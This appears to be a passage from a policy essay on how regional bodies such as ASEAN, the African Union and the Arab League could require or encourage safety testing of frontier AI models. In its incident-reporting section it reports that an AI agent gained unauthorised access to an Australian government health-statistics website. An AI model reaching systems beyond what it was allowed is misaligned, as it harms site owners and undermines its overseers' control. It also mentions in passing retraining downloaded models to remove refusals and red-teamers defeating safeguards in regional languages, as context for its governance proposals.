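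Millions of people may use a free chatbot without bringing the developer any profit, so a region's population is a poor measure of its leverage. Some regions have other sources of leverage, such as the Gulf states' capital and electricity. A developer might accept a loss in one region to discourage others from copying that region's testing rule, or stay in an unprofitable market because it expects growth there.

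A government has less bargaining power once its schools and ministries depend on a model, so a region would do better to adopt a testing requirement early.

### Models that anyone can download

The threat of exclusion is weak when a developer posts a model on the internet for free. The developer may earn almost nothing directly from users in the region, so P is close to zero and exclusion would cost it little. It also doesn't need to offer the model in the region, because someone in Nairobi can download it from a server in another country and keep the copy. A user with some technical skill can also retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

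A region could instead require the report from local businesses, such as a telephone company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model. This would cover most ordinary customers, but a small start-up could not afford a $5 million report, and a criminal who ran the model at home would not file one.

One advantage of downloadable models for regulators is that anybody can test them thoroughly without the developer's permission. An African or Arab institute could study such a model the day it appeared and warn the public about what it found. But the model would already be out, so the warning would come too late to affect the decision to release it.

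### Accepting another authority's tests

Most regions can't yet enforce a full rule requiring tests before release, so they might start with mutual recognition, which is the easiest option. For instance, a region could accept the report that developers already write for the EU and add only a test in the region's own languages.

Governments in the region would need a reason to trust the test results. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). It would cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red teaming. If laboratories in Jakarta and Singapore followed the same method, each could repeat the other's test and check whether the results agreed. Governments would still have to decide how bad a result must be before they restrict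 a model.

Mutual recognition also depends on the other authority continuing its work. If the EU weakened its rules, every region that relied on European reports would get weaker reports.

### Conditions on government purchases

A government can set conditions as a customer without passing an AI law. A health ministry that buys a chatbot could require the supplier by contract to provide its test results, let independent experts test the product and give notice before changing the underlying model. If the supplier broke these terms, the ministry could stop paying without waiting for a new regulator.

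Regional bodies could make this easier by writing a standard contract for their members. The African Union might find a standard contract more practical than a continental law, since a ministry could use it for its next purchase. Several ministries could also buy together, which would increase the profit at stake for the supplier.

The contract would protect only people who used that product. It would not cover a dangerous model that the government had not bought, and it would not automatically apply to free products. If a company offered schools a free chatbot, the education ministry would have to attach the same conditions to its permission.

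### Shared incident reporting

Members could also agree to tell one another when an AI system causes serious harm. Lee reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. If the same happened in Thailand, a quick warning could prompt Malaysia and Vietnam to check their own health websites for traces of the agent.

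The agreement would have to define a serious incident, name a contact in each country and set a deadline for reporting it. Countries could borrow the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, though even a quick report would come too late for the first victim. They would also have to keep some details secret until the affected organisation had fixed the weakness.

Tan Kiat How, the Singaporean minister who has argued for common ground on incident reporting, also wants countries to agree on when a test result should lead to extra safeguards. For example, if a model proved able to carry out advanced cyberattacks, its developer might have to limit which systems it could reach, record its actions and make sure a person could stop it. Countries could accept the same trigger and still write different laws.

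### Joint tests in regional languages

Regional bodies are well placed to test models in languages that developers neglect. Singapore has held a red-teaming challenge in which people tried to defeat models' safeguards. They succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

This work need not take much staff time. Testing two models on the 699 prompts from the network's exercise would produce 1,398 answers to mark in each language. If each answer took two minutes, another illustrative figure, one person could mark them all in about 47 hours. A second marker would double the hours but catch many mistakes. Writing good prompts would take longer, especially if the team adapted them to local laws and customs.

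ASEAN could ask each member to handle one or two languages while Singapore ran the models. This would be a practical start, but it would repeat the arrangement that left Kenya without control of its own tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead part of an exercise, have direct access to the models and be free to reuse the tests. Singapore could run the models in the first year and train the others to do so in the second.

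Africa already has researchers for this kind of work. One group built AfroBench, which tests AI models in 64 African languages. It mainly measures how well models perform, and many of its tasks come from English, so the researchers would have to add safety tests based on local problems. The Arab League could support similar work on Arabic dialects.

Even a voluntary test could affect a developer that cared about its reputation. If ASEAN published a table showing that one company's chatbot gave dangerous instructions in Khmer and a competitor's did not, Cambodian ministries would have good reason to buy the competitor's.

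### A study of 327 documents

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue more optimistically in *Pragmatic pluralism* that regional bodies don't need a rule like the EU's, because their own methods can work just as well. They base this on 327 official documents and press releases on AI published between 2015 and 2024: 72 from APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of 21 economies), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20, a group of major economies that isn't a regional organisation.

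The researchers first used a large language model to label the subjects in each document. They then checked the quotations themselves and grouped the labels into themes. Finally, they drew a network linking each organisation to every theme that its documents mentioned at least eight times.

All four organisations shared ten themes, including education, jobs, climate and gender equality. Turobov and colleagues argue that the organisations agree on which problems to solve and differ only in their tools, and conclude that the safety outcome is the same. They call this "functional equivalence". To reduce bias, for instance, APEC favours supervised experiments, ASEAN advises companies to build in safeguards, and the G20 calls for more varied training data.

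Their documents can't support that conclusion, because they can show what an organisation wants companies to do, but not whether any company did it or whether bias fell as a result. The study also makes some advice sound firmer than it is. It says that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards, although the sentence it quotes from ASEAN's guide says only that companies "should" have them. The study ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover ASEAN's safety network, ASEAN's binding digital agreement or the first years of the African strategy.

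The list of ten shared themes is less encouraging for safety testing than the authors' argument, since it includes neither testing nor safety. "AI risks" was one of the fifteen most common themes in the African Union's and the G20's documents, but not in ASEAN's or APEC's.

Turobov and colleagues answer the complaint that regional frameworks have no enforcement by arguing that training people is itself a way to enforce the rules, because a country without trained staff can't carry out complex safety checks however strict its law is. This is a good argument about governments, but it works less well for frontier developers. They already have the staff to test their models and may prefer not to share the results, and training officials in Laos would not give them a reason to share.

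Equivalence is still useful if authorities apply it to results. The EU could accept a Singaporean test without asking Singapore to copy the AI Act, as long as both tests could find the same dangers. To check this, each authority could give the other's testers a model with a known weakness and see whether they find it.

### Regional rules or global ones

Supporters of regional rules often point to speed. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* says blocs such as ASEAN move fast enough "to make rules stick" while superpower rivalry delays global rules. Louisa Tomar writes in the Diplomatic Courier that neighbours often understand one another's markets and languages, so they can write rules that suit local firms.

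No regional rule outside the EU yet requires testing of frontier models, so there is little evidence that countries comply with such rules. ASEAN has published advice faster than the United Nations could negotiate a treaty, but its guides are voluntary, and binding treaties are slow to negotiate at any level.

The main worry about regional rules is fragmentation. If Africa, ASEAN, the Arab states and the EU each designed its own report, a developer would have to do similar work four times. It might launch first in the region with the easiest test, or keep its best models out of the smaller markets. Some differences are justified, such as tests in Swahili or Arabic. There is less reason to test four times whether the same model can help someone make a virus, because the danger doesn't depend much on where the user lives.

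Singapore has tried to work both regionally and internationally. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, its digital minister presented ASEAN's digital agreement as a way to develop common rules for data and described Singapore's work on testing with international standards bodies (Teo, in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged governments to explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He also suggested an international institution that could set common technical standards. His examples were the International Telecommunication Union, which does this for telephone and digital networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

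Balakrishnan was concerned about people losing control of autonomous systems, criminals using AI to make weapons, and political and economic disruption. He thought it was too late to stop development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He called instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He compared shared rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing and Singapore.

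The proposal has some support. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also used the General Assembly to call for a common legal framework. In a declaration led by Finland and Norway, the EU and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, called for binding international oversight of frontier models.

A global rule would solve two problems that regional rules can't. Developers could not avoid it by moving their sales to a neighbouring region, and small countries would not have to bargain alone. It could also cover downloadable models more effectively, since the most important decision is whether the developer releases the files. But it would work only if the countries where developers are based, above all the United States and China, joined and enforced it.

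A framework convention would also take time. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but it set no binding targets for individual countries. Those came in the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005 and which the United States never ratified. An AI convention could take less time, but frontier developers might still release many generations of models before it required any testing.

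Regional bodies could use that time to try out tests and share the results with the negotiators. Their work would be easiest to combine if they agreed early on a common report format, with one part on dangers that are the same everywhere and another on each region's languages and laws. A developer could then write the common part once, and a future UN body could take over that part without making the regions start again.
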